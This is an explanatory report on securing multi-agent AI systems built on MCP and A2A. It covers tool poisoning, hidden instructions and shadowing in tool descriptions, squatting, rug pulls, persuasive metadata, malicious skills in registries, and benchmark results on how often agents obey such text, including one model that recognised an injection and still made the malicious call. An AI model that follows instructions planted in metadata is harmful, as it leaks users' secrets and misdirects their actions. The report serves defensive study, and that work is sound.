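# Securing multi-agent AI systems against malicious tool and agent descriptions: open problems

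## How AI agents find and choose tools and other agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a request by calling software tools in a loop, using each result to decide the next step. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass tasks, messages or results to one another, often under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and chooses which tools or agents handle each part. The orchestrator bases these choices largely on written descriptions, and each tool's description comes from its publisher. A publisher who writes a false description, or hides an instruction in it, can therefore steer an agent before any tool has run. Because agents share catalogues and hand work to each other, one bad description can reach many systems.

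The two most important open standards here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as a common way for agents to discover and call tools. Before MCP, each pairing of a model with a tool needed its own connector, so N models and M tools could require N×M integrations. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) says a shared standard reduces this to N+M. Google introduced A2A in April 2025, which lets agents discover one another and delegate tasks. Both standards now belong to the Linux Foundation's family of projects.

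### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan tomorrow's drive to the airport, checking the weather and avoiding tolls. The assistant's orchestrator is connected to an MCP server for weather, but not to one for maps.

MCP calls the application around the model the host, and the host runs a client for each server to exchange messages with it. The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the parameters it accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The weather server might list a tool named `get_weather` with a one-line description and a schema that has one required field for the location. The reply can also include annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data.

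The documentation calls the description "human-readable", but a human may never read it. The host copies it into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. This is the first point at which text from an unknown party enters the context. There can be a lot of this text. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random and tried to start each one. The 195 that ran advertised 2,766 tools, with a median of eight per server and a maximum of 300. The host reads the list more than once, because each reply has a limited lifetime (five minutes in the documentation's example) and a server can announce that its tools have changed.

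MCP's designers made tools "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them based on the context and the user's prompt. They recommend that a human always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not require any particular way of asking the user.

Agents often have to choose among several tools that do the same job. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found 18 tools from different servers that all send an email through Gmail, with names as similar as `send_gmail_message` and `gmail_send_email`. Of the 1.33 million tools they extracted, 98.5% had at least one working alternative and 74.1% had at least 20. When tools are nearly equivalent, their names and descriptions are most of what the model can use to choose between them. How the host presents the tools also affects performance.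 When Tang and colleagues grouped tools by function instead of giving a flat list, all four models they tested completed more tasks, by up to 12 percentage points where the list was crowded. Names don't reliably identify tools, because a tool's name only has to be unique within its own server, and server names aren't guaranteed to be unique either.

The model then fills in the arguments, here the name of a city, and the client sends them to the server in a `tools/call` request. This request sends the user's data outside the host, which is why the documentation advises clients to show the user the inputs first. The server returns a result, which can be text, images, links, whole documents or structured data. The client adds the result to the model's context, so third-party text enters the context a second time. Error messages also enter this way, because clients are supposed to pass them to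 the model so that it can correct the call and retry.

Advertisers already reach agents through tool results. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, called read-only tools on public MCP servers in November 2026 and confirmed paid or affiliate content in the results of 226 of them. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label. The label is text in the model's context, so the user sees it only if the model includes it in its response.

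The remaining task is the route. The orchestrator has no map tool, so it looks for an agent that can do the job. An A2A agent describes its identity, skills and address in a JSON file called an Agent Card, which it publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. A client can also get the card from a registry or from its own configuration. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a builder's guide to the current version of the protocol, explains that a routing agent reads the skills part of the card when it decides where to send work, and that the sample requests there are "closer to product copy than to documentation". The card is the third body of outside text that the orchestrator reads, and its author wrote it to win the job.

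The orchestrator authenticates itself and sends a message asking for a toll-free route. The remote agent can answer at once or open a task, which moves through several states until it completes, fails, is canceled or is rejected. The agent can pause the task to ask for more information or a fresh login, and Lotfi and colleagues note that this loop may repeat without limit. The agent's questions, progress reports and finally the route go into the orchestrator's context. These messages are the fourth point of entry, which can stay open as long as the task runs.

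### Why the model has no firm line between data and instructions

A conventional program can keep commands and data separate. For example, a database can accept a query with blanks and receive the values separately, so that no value can become a command. A language model receives both in one sequence, in which the host joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers mark the source of each part and train models to give some parts more weight than others, but this training produces only a tendency, which nothing outside the model enforces.

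Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, exploits this. When the term came into use in 2022, it mostly meant users typing instructions that overrode the developer's. In 2023, researchers described the indirect form, in which the instruction arrives inside a web page, an email or other material that the model reads on the user's behalf. All four entry points in the airport example are open to indirect injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed the equivalent flaw in databases.

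Tool descriptions are harder to secure than web pages. A model can be told to ignore any instructions it finds on a web page, but it could hardly use a tool if it ignored all the directions in tool descriptions. A description explains when to use the tool and what to put in each field, and it may also specify which call to make first. For example, Model Context Protocol advises server authors to state in a tool's description how long a shopping basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account before creating one.

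A description's text alone cannot establish which directions its publisher is entitled to give. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about agents in *Agent-Canary-Mas*. Authentication establishes who returned a result, but the application still has to determine whether that participant has authority over the record or decision in question.

### How the two protocols differ

MCP tools serve a host, which selects the servers to connect and sees every tool schema, call and result. A2A agents are peers, and the protocol's designers deliberately made them opaque. A client receives the card, a task identifier, the task's states and the output, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Companies that would never expose their internal systems can therefore cooperate, but, as Lotfi and colleagues stress, a client cannot verify what the remote agent did with the data or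 credentials it received.

They also describe MCP servers as being under full host control, which seems too strong. That description fits a server running on the user's own machine, but a host can't look inside a remote server any more than it can look inside a remote agent. According to Afsar, by 22 August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in the official registry were available only as remote services and 43.6% only as local packages. The remaining difference between using a tool and using an agent is how much the host delegates. The host calls a tool by sending a request with declared fields, whereas it gives an agent a goal and lets the agent choose how to reach it.

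The agent that plans the route will probably also call MCP servers, as Ghumare expects A2A agents to do. Tool descriptions written by strangers then enter that agent's context too, and the orchestrator receives only that agent's output.

### Registries and skills

A person or agent most likely found the weather server through a registry, a shared catalogue or marketplace where people and agents find and install tools, skills or other agents. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official registry for MCP as a central repository of metadata whose backers include Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft. It opened in preview in September 2025. The launch announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025) presented it as a starting point for other catalogues, with publishers entering information about their own servers and downstream marketplaces adapting it for their users. Moderation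 relies on complaints, so anyone can flag an entry for spam, malicious code or impersonation, and the maintainers can then block it and remove it retroactively.

An agent gets access to a server listed in a registry when someone installs the server's package or adds its address to a client's configuration. Developers can do this with one click from GitHub's own MCP registry.

The official registry does not hold the tools' descriptions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in them, because the registry's format has no place for one. Tang and colleagues found that other marketplaces rarely list a server's tools either. A person who browses the catalogue therefore reads a description of the server, while the model later reads the tool descriptions, which the server sends directly when the client connects.

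A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads and follows. Its core is usually a text file called SKILL.md. (A2A uses the same word for a capability that an agent advertises on its card.) *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that a skill with little or no executable code can still direct an agent to run shell commands, use the network or read credentials. Agents deliberately load a skill's text as instructions rather than data, even when a third party wrote it.

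Large companies now distribute skills to connect agents to their services. The survey in *@skills* (2026) counts 138 from AWS, 92 from Google and 70 from Elastic. Agents are also starting to choose skills themselves. In *Skill-Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to find skills for a small spreadsheet job on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Over three runs, it returned 11 different skills. They then propose a method for the agent to assemble a set of skills from several marketplaces, but acknowledge that no step considers security. They also write that a marketplace record does not show who published a skill or what it may do once installed.

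### How large the supply is

| What was counted | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in the official MCP registry | 24,135, up from 16,548 on 14 July | 22 August 2026 | Afsar |
| Distinct MCP server projects across 17 marketplaces | 124,267 | published October 2026 | Tang and colleagues |
| Remote MCP endpoints with a public trace | 332,130, of which 101,363 answered without a login | 12 November 2026 | Pouryousef and colleagues |
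| Skills on ClawHub | over 85,000 | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| Skill files indexed by the SkillsMP platform | over 4 million | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| Organisations that support A2A | more than 150 | August 2026 | Ghumare |

These numbers measure different things, so adding them up would be misleading. The marketplaces also overlap heavily. Tang and colleagues started from 368,754 valid listings, about three for every distinct project. Even two counts of the same registry in the same month differ. Kraishan found 21,643 servers in August, and a two-week gap between the snapshots would be enough to explain the difference at the growth rate Afsar measured, roughly 195 servers a day.

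Many published servers also don't work. In Afsar's random sample, only 48.8% of servers completed the opening exchange, while 37.5% failed to start and 13.3% required credentials. Growth is uneven as well. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings on ClawHub in March 2026 and 65,175 on 22 June, but fewer than 3,000 were added in the next three weeks. The A2A figure measures institutional support, not the number of live agents. MCP is clearly in heavy use, though. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

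### What containment means

If the weather server turns out to be malicious, containment means finding who is affected, withdrawing the malicious item, stopping further spread and undoing lasting effects.

Responders have to identify which hosts connected to the server and which tasks had its text in their context. To withdraw the server, they have to remove it from the registry, the marketplaces that copied the entry, the configuration files that point to it, and the tool lists that clients have stored. They also have to stop its influence from spreading, because the orchestrator may already have passed on what it read, and the agent that planned the route received a message that could carry the server's influence without naming it. Finally, they have to address effects that outlast the task, such as an altered file, a payment, or a note in an agent's memory that will shape its later work.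 Some of these effects cannot be fully reversed. For example, replacing a leaked password does not take back what someone has already read with it.

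## What counts as an attack through metadata

A metadata attack uses the fields that describe a tool or another agent, such as the name, description and parameter schema, to make an agent do something its user did not ask for and would not want. The tool itself may work correctly, so the weather server in the airport example could harm its users even if its code had no faults. In several kinds of attack, the tool never runs.

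Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the best-known form of this attack, tool poisoning, which is prompt injection through a tool's metadata. The security company published it on 1 April 2025 with two demonstrations on Cursor, a coding agent. In one, the researchers gave Cursor a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also contained an instruction to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents in a spare parameter. Cursor followed the instruction. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation dialog left out the stolen text.

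The other demonstration added a trusted email tool from a second server. The adding tool's description now included a false rule about email, and Cursor sent the user's messages to the attacker's address even though the user had named a different recipient. Two demonstrations on one product are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed, but they show that one publisher's description can change what an agent does with another publisher's tool.

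### Six kinds of attack

| Kind | What the publisher does | Does the publisher's own tool have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Makes a tool look like the best choice | Yes |
| Hidden instruction | Puts a command to the model in the metadata | No |
| Altered arguments | Gets the model to change what it sends to a legitimate tool | No |
| Shadowing | Changes how the model uses or understands someone else's tool | No |
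| Tool squatting | Imitates a name or identity, or claims a false capability | Usually |
| Rug pull | Changes the metadata after someone has approved it | Depends on the new text |

These kinds of attack overlap because some are defined by what the text does to the model and others by how it reaches the model. For example, a rug pull can deliver a hidden instruction, and a squatter may also rely on persuasion.

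In persuasion, the publisher claims quality or breadth in the description, and the model compares the available descriptions and picks the one that sounds best. A filter that looks for commands will miss this because persuasion doesn't involve any.

The model receives a tool's whole description, including any instructions hidden from the user. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tool poisoning, distinguishes two effects such an instruction can have. In function hijacking, the model calls a legitimate tool that the task doesn't call for, such as a file reader when the user has asked for the time. In parameter tampering, the model makes the call the user expects but fills in a value the attacker wants. Tampering is harder to spot in a log, because the log shows an action the user requested, such as sending an email.

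Cursor's misdirected emails involved both altered arguments and shadowing. Shadowing can also be less direct. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, point out that a description that heavily emphasises user data can lead a model to infer that the harmless tools listed with it need personal data too. The description doesn't have to name those tools, because the model interprets all the descriptions together.

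*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) takes the idea of squatting from internet domain names. It defines tool squatting as the deceptive registration or representation of a tool, capability or resource to mislead other agents or exploit how they discover tools. The definition also covers agents. A malicious agent can publish an Agent Card that advertises skills it lacks or copies a trusted agent's identity.

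Squatting on a tool's name can work even against a model that ignores every injected instruction. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) explains why, using the example of WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to an agent. Squatting on a tool's name, or substituting one tool for another, changes which tools the agent can see and call. The model may then reason correctly and still call the wrong tool, because the right one is missing or has a duplicate.

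In a rug pull, the publisher replaces a description after the user or a reviewer has approved it. Invariant Labs compared this to software package indexes, where a publisher can upload a harmless package and later make it malicious. The approval may have been right for the original text, but it now covers text that nobody has reviewed.

### What falls outside the class

Malicious code in a tool takes effect when a machine runs it, whatever the model believes about the tool. Malicious metadata takes effect by influencing the model, which then acts with the agent's permissions, including its access to tools from other publishers. A reviewer who checks only the code or only the metadata can therefore miss an attack in the other. Invariant Labs' adding function returns a correct sum, so a reviewer who checks only what the function does will find nothing wrong. A tool with an accurate, modest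 description can also contain code that steals passwords.

Attackers can combine a false description with malicious code. Narajala and colleagues describe a rogue administrator who registers a fake code-analysis server under an impressive description so that agents will choose it. The server then inserts backdoors into the code they send it. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded malicious code from their benchmark and counted an attack as successful only if a legitimate tool carried out the harmful action. They reasoned that calls to familiar tools attract less suspicion, and that a newly installed tool may lack the permissions an attacker needs.

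Instructions in a tool's results are another related but separate problem, because they reach the model only after it calls the tool. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts from benchmarks about tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked, so an attack's success rate in one kind of test is a poor predictor of its success rate in the other.

Honest mistakes also don't count as attacks. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that MCP server descriptions have no established standard, tend to be short, and vary widely. A mismatch between a description and a tool's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of malice, as the developer may just have forgotten to update the description.

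### When advertising becomes an attack

Persuasion is the hard case to classify because every publisher wants its tool to be used. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary promotion affects which tool a model uses. They took test questions that each needed one tool, added a second tool with an identical interface, and edited only the second tool's description. Adding one sentence that claimed the tool was superior and asked the model to prioritize it made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the edited tool more than seven times as often as the original. Combining edits raised this to more than eleven times.

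Some of the edits were of a kind that any product page might contain. A claim of active maintenance made GPT-4.1 use a tool over four times as often as its unedited twin. Mentioning a well-known company or person brought gains of 9% to 44% with GPT-4.1 and almost nothing with Qwen2.5-7B. Even without any edit, the models were far from neutral. Given two identical tools with identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the one listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. (The researchers tested both orders to cancel this out.)

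The users in this experiment would have lost nothing, because both tools did the same thing and the share of questions the models handled correctly hardly changed. Faghih and colleagues therefore describe the effect both as an opportunity for developers to promote their tools and as a weakness that others can exploit.

Companies that run tool directories have had to decide which descriptions to prohibit. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require each tool description to explain when to use the tool, but forbid publishers to recommend use beyond the user's explicit intent and the plugin's purpose. They also ban comparisons with other products, unverifiable claims, and any text that manipulates how the model selects or uses other plugins. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy requires descriptions to match the tool's actual function and prohibits interference with calls to other tools. In its submission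 checklist, Anthropic tells publishers to describe what the tool does without telling Claude how to behave, and it rejects descriptions that promote products and services. The most effective sentence in Faghih and colleagues' experiment would break both companies' rules.

However, a description can break a tool store's rules without being an attack, and the obvious tests for an attack don't work very well. Testing for falsehood works poorly because a claim that a tool is actively maintained may be true, and a claim that it is "best" can rarely be checked. An instruction to the agent isn't enough to identify an attack, since both companies require publishers to say when an agent should call the tool. Testing for concealment helps with encoded text but not with a boast that anyone can read.

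A better test is whether the user would accept the action as part of the task after seeing the text and what it caused. Praising a weather tool in its description is advertising if the tool then returns a forecast. If the same praise leads the model to call a tool that requires the user's home address and bank details, the publisher is attacking the user. The case is harder to classify when a publisher tells the model to ignore rival weather tools and then supplies an excellent forecast. Both companies forbid this, and it has the form of shadowing, but the user might not mind.

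Nobody can apply the test to the description alone, because the judgement depends on what data the tool asks for, what it does with the data, and what the user wanted.

### The Attractive Metadata Attack

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, showed in August 2025 how far persuasion could go when the tool behind it was malicious. They model an agent's choice of tool in one line:

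chosen tool = arg max over *t* in *T* of *S*(*q*, *O*, *P*, Meta(*t*))

*T* is the set of available tools, *q* the user's request, *O* what the agent has observed so far, *P* the system prompt and Meta(*t*) the tool's metadata. *S* is a notional score for how strongly the agent prefers each tool, and doesn't exist as a separate piece of software. The agent takes the tool with the highest score. The weakness is that a tool's publisher fully controls Meta(*t*), one of the four inputs to *S*, and nothing in the formula checks whether the metadata is true.

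The researchers simulated ten work settings, including IT operations and portfolio management. Each agent held an invented user's personal details and had a system-prompt instruction not to disclose them. The attacker knew the agent's field and existing tools in the targeted version of the attack, but neither in the untargeted version. The table shows how often the agent called the malicious tool, with and without a system-prompt rule to reject suspicious tools.

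| Model | Targeted | Targeted, with rule | Untargeted | Untargeted, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 89.0% | 83.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 90.4% | 76.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5% | 94.5% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 77.1% | 23.1% | 11.2% |

Once an agent chose the tool, it nearly always handed over the data. For every model, the score for leaked personal details was within two percentage points of the success rate, despite instructions not to disclose them.

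Mo and colleagues also tried rewriting the user's request to remove injected content. In the targeted setting, this lowered the success rate by about five points for Gemma and had almost no effect for the other models, which makes sense because the persuasive text was never in the request. They conclude that both defences were nearly useless, which is fair for the targeted attacks but too harsh for the untargeted ones, where the rule cut success by 19 to 22 points on the two most vulnerable models. Using MCP, which passes descriptions to the model without evaluating them, made only a modest difference in the targeted setting, where the attack still succeeded in 81% to 88% of cases.

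The targeted attack in Mo and colleagues' study succeeded mostly because of the way the agents chose tools. When the researchers asked a language model to write appealing metadata, without refining it, the attack succeeded in 72% to 90% of cases. Refining the metadata over many rounds added 4 to 12 percentage points.

The claim that the attack barely disturbs the user's task fits the targeted setting, where agents completed 86% to nearly 100% of tasks. In the untargeted setting, however, GPT-4o-mini completed only 46%, which a user would surely notice. The experiments also used four models that are now old, and they start with the malicious tool already in the agent's toolset, so they measure how often an agent picks it and not how easily a publisher gets it there.

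The paper ends with a call for execution-level defences, stronger tool verification, and ways to secure multi-agent systems against metadata attacks. An execution-level defence is a control outside the model that allows, changes, blocks or confines an action when it is about to run. The call follows from the experiment, because if the metadata is valid and contains no command, a defender has to check who published the tool, what it actually does, and what the agent is about to send it. In a multi-agent system, the defender must also know what other agents will do with the result.

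### From proposed calls to stolen secrets

MCPTox, by Wang and colleagues, was the first broad measurement of how often hidden instructions succeed. It ran 1,348 test cases, written around 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools, on 20 model settings. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. More capable models were often more susceptible, which Wang and colleagues attribute to these models following instructions better.

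MCPTox recorded which calls a model chose to make but did not confirm that they did any damage. It also could not separate the model's contribution from that of the agent framework, the software library that developers use to connect a model to its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined both issues in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, presented in November 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 set-ups, for 9,720 combinations. Eleven set-ups were frameworks, such as LangChain and CrewAI. The twelfth was OpenAI's programming interface used directly, which they count as a framework for convenience.

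In each run the agent had a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. Another web server stood in for the attacker's and logged whatever reached it. The user's request was always harmless.

Shaikh and Montaruli report that attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs, or 22.9%. This excludes 237 runs that ended in errors and 268 that they skipped, mostly because some frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. With all 9,720 combinations as the denominator, the rate would be 21.7%. Counting only the errors as well would change the reported rate slightly, to 22.4% if all were failed attacks or 24.9% if all were successes. A second full run gave an overall rate within 0.1 points of the first.

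What counts as success matters more. The study sorts the successes by the strength of the evidence:

| Evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of judged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The attacker's server received a request | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The attacker's server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

By the strictest count, attackers verifiably got the secret in 2.8% of judged runs, which is probably too low as an estimate of real harm. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs with the weakest evidence, the agent called a tool on the malicious server. In the experiment that tool recorded the call and made no web request, so the log of the attacker's web server stayed empty. A real attacker running the malicious server would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290 runs, the agent read the planted file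 but didn't send it anywhere, which is only a step towards theft. The 22.9% is best read as how often an agent acted on the malicious metadata.

The figure also covers more than metadata, because some scenarios put instructions in tool results or the agent's memory. Shaikh and Montaruli aimed 26 of the 45 scenarios at tool descriptions, and attacks in their main class, direct tool poisoning, succeeded in 27.2% of 5,359 judged runs. The most successful class, attacks on how the agent filled in a call's parameters, succeeded in 51.9% of runs, but there were only 208 of them. Shadowing succeeded in 13.9%. Instructions in invisible characters never worked. Instructions in a language other than English, which presented the theft as a compliance step, worked 66.0% of the time, so safety training in English may not carry over fully to other languages.

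### What the frameworks contribute

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the eleven frameworks and found no intentional defence against poisoned descriptions. Each framework passes the publisher's text to the model without checking it for instructions, encoded content or unusual length, and none compares a new description with the previous one. Some have features that limit what an agent can do afterwards, such as a sandbox or a request for confirmation, but these do not change the description.

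Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons that had little to do with security:

- **Pydantic AI** had a rate of 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. Fourteen scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name, and the refusal stopped 250 runs before the model saw anything. Without those runs the rate would be 25.0%, in line with the rest.
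- **AG2** had a rate of 4.6% because the part of it that executes calls rarely completed the outgoing request. The models still tried to make the malicious calls.
- **smolagents** had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as pieces of Python code and has the model write code to use them.

Pydantic AI's accidental success suggests that a simple rule about names offers some protection against squatting. It also reveals a weakness in the comparison. For LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, smolagents and LlamaIndex, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version when names collided, because the frameworks' own connectors would otherwise fail or drop one of the tools. Without this merging, some of those frameworks might have blocked some of the fourteen scenarios, as Pydantic AI did.

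The nine averages are similar because the differences cancel out when all the models are averaged together, but the framework can still matter for a single model. For any one model, the gap between the best and worst of the nine was typically about 10 points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5 points.

### Why the vendors rejected the reports

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The organisations' reasons show where each one thinks the responsibility lies.

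The MCP SDK team responded to a report about rug pulls by saying that hosts protect against them by reviewing tool calls, and that a notification the attacker controls cannot provide that protection. LangChain responded to one report by saying that its library should pass on MCP information unchanged and that "this is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It responded to another, about arguments that bypassed validation against the tool's schema, by saying that the software was working as intended.

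Microsoft's reason was that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. (AutoGen is separate from AG2, the community-run offshoot in the measurements.) Haystack's maker, deepset, also called the behaviour a matter of trusted configuration. It expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service, but it promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

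Each of these answers is defensible on its own. The developers of a general-purpose library don't know which directions a particular application should accept, and a library that silently rewrote descriptions would break legitimate tools. Shaikh and Montaruli's own pattern-matching scanner stopped fewer than half of their scenarios. Microsoft is also right that something has already gone wrong when a user installs a malicious server.

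Calling a server "trusted" does not specify what it is trusted to do. A user who installs a weather server trusts it with the name of a city but has not agreed to let its publisher decide where emails go, and any description in the shared context can change where they go. The MCP team's preferred remedy, review by the host, works only if the host shows the reviewer enough information, which Cursor's dialog in 2025 did not. The five rejections mean that a developer who picks one of these frameworks should not assume that somebody else has checked the descriptions, though the sample is too small to prove that nobody in the industry accepts responsibility.

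### Whether better models will solve the problem

Even if frameworks add little, the models may become good enough on their own. The best evidence for this comes from the same study, which used eighteen models as their providers served them in late July 2026. The table shows eleven of them, and the other seven fell between 12.5% and 44.1%.

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
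| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 of 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newest models in the test did far better than its previous generation. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs, or 42% of its judged runs, citing the poisoned description. In MCPTox a year earlier, no model's refusal rate had reached 3%. The finding that more capable models are more vulnerable no longer holds for all models, and the choice of model matters much more than the choice of framework.

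Newer models are not always safer, though. Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the differences most likely come from how much each provider invests in alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, but they did not test this. Some of the protection may also come from outside the model. Most of the runs missing from Fable 5's total are missing because the provider's content filter stopped them before the model produced any output.

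A low attack success rate on one test is also a weak guide to the rate on another. Attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 more than 60% of the time in MCPTox, but only 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. Gemma 3 27B had a rate of 4.1% in the latter, but it chose Mo and colleagues' persuasive tool in 95.6% of targeted cases. The experiments differ in many ways, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the Gemma result fits the idea that resisting suspicious commands and resisting persuasion are separate abilities. Shaikh and Montaruli's test can't show how the strongest models respond to persuasion, because it checks for stolen files and contact with the attacker, and a model that merely preferred a tool for its persuasive description would pass.

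The scenarios were also fixed and drawn from published techniques, which may have appeared in the models' training data. An attacker can try many variations and keep whichever one works on the target model. Researchers have also produced poisoned descriptions that evade automated detection.

In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, its output identified the text as a prompt injection, but the model still made the malicious call. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a model can recognise an attack and still take part in it. A monitor that only checked whether the model had recognised the attack would have passed all four.

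Even a nearly perfect model protects only the agent that runs on it. The user in the airport example could choose Fable 5 for the orchestrator, but the remote agent that plans the route might, without the user knowing, run on a model that fails half the time.

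## Why a malicious entry in a shared registry is hard to recall

Removing a malicious tool or skill from a registry stops new installations, but people who already have it keep their copies. Most of the evidence comes from skills, where researchers have documented several real campaigns.

### How one entry reaches many agents

Publishing a skill takes little effort. In early 2026, ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), and no marketplace tied publications to a verified identity. Anyone who searches the catalogue can find a published skill, but downloads are unevenly distributed. Xiong and Zhang counted 62.3 million downloads on ClawHub by 22 June 2026. The top 1% of listings had 21% of them, while the median listing had 515 downloads. An attacker whose skill gets near the top can therefore reach far more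 agents than one with hundreds of obscure skills.

When an agent searches for skills on its own, it may install one that no person has read. An installed skill can also send the agent to other skills by the same publisher.

Copies spread the entry further. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the catalogues skillsmp and skills.rest find skills mainly by crawling public GitHub repositories. A skill on GitHub can therefore appear in a catalogue that its author never contacted. Anyone can also fork a repository (copy it to their own account), and the fork can outlast the original.

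A new skill can seem trustworthy because of older ones. GitHub users star whole repositories, so a skill added to a popular repository appears beside stars given before it was added. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that skillsmp displays stars and ClawHub displays downloads. Attackers can also inflate download counts, as they did on ClawHub in early 2026. Users have little else to judge by. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment.

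A malicious skill gets its permissions from the user. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that it can act through the agent's authenticated sessions. A company's email or cloud service then receives requests from a valid login.

### How skills differ from packages on npm

Package registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python) have the same problems with lookalike names, cloned projects and malicious updates. Removing a package from npm doesn't delete installed copies either. But many software projects keep a lock file, which records the exact version of every package they use. Automated tools compare these versions with published warnings and propose replacements.

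Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that authors publish skills on ClawHub without these aids. The researchers examined all 48,682 skills there in March 2026, looking for accidental flaws, not malice. Among skills whose outside packages they could identify, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known flaw. In 78.3% of those cases, the flaw was already public when the author published the skill, whereas most vulnerable npm packages become vulnerable only after release. These figures are better evidence of poor maintenance than of immediate danger, because an agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

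The larger difference is that an agent follows the instructions in a skill's documentation, while a package manager ignores documentation. The framework around the agent doesn't run a skill's installer automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md each time it uses the skill. Li and colleagues found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky installation commands in SKILL.md files as in installers, depending on how they searched, so scanning only the installers would miss most of them.

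Malicious authors also rely mainly on SKILL.md. Of the 632 harmful elements that Liu and colleagues identified in the malicious skills they confirmed, 84.2% were in this file and 8.5% were in executable code. Only 33.1% of the elements were attacks through instructions, such as telling the agent to hide something from its user. Many of the others were ordinary commands, such as one to download and run a program, which the author had put in the documentation for the agent to carry out.

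Copies of a malicious instruction are also harder to find when it is written in prose. A security team can search for a known file by its hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, but changing one word changes the hash and may leave the instruction's effect intact. Small changes can also make a harmless skill malicious. Liu and colleagues found a clone of a legitimate 484-line skill in which three added lines made the agent run a supposed backup script that uploaded the user's files.

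### AIR's demonstration

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed how a skill could become harmful without any change to its files (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR built a skill for designing a web page with Stitch, a real Google tool, and submitted it to a GitHub marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, where it was accepted a few days later. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

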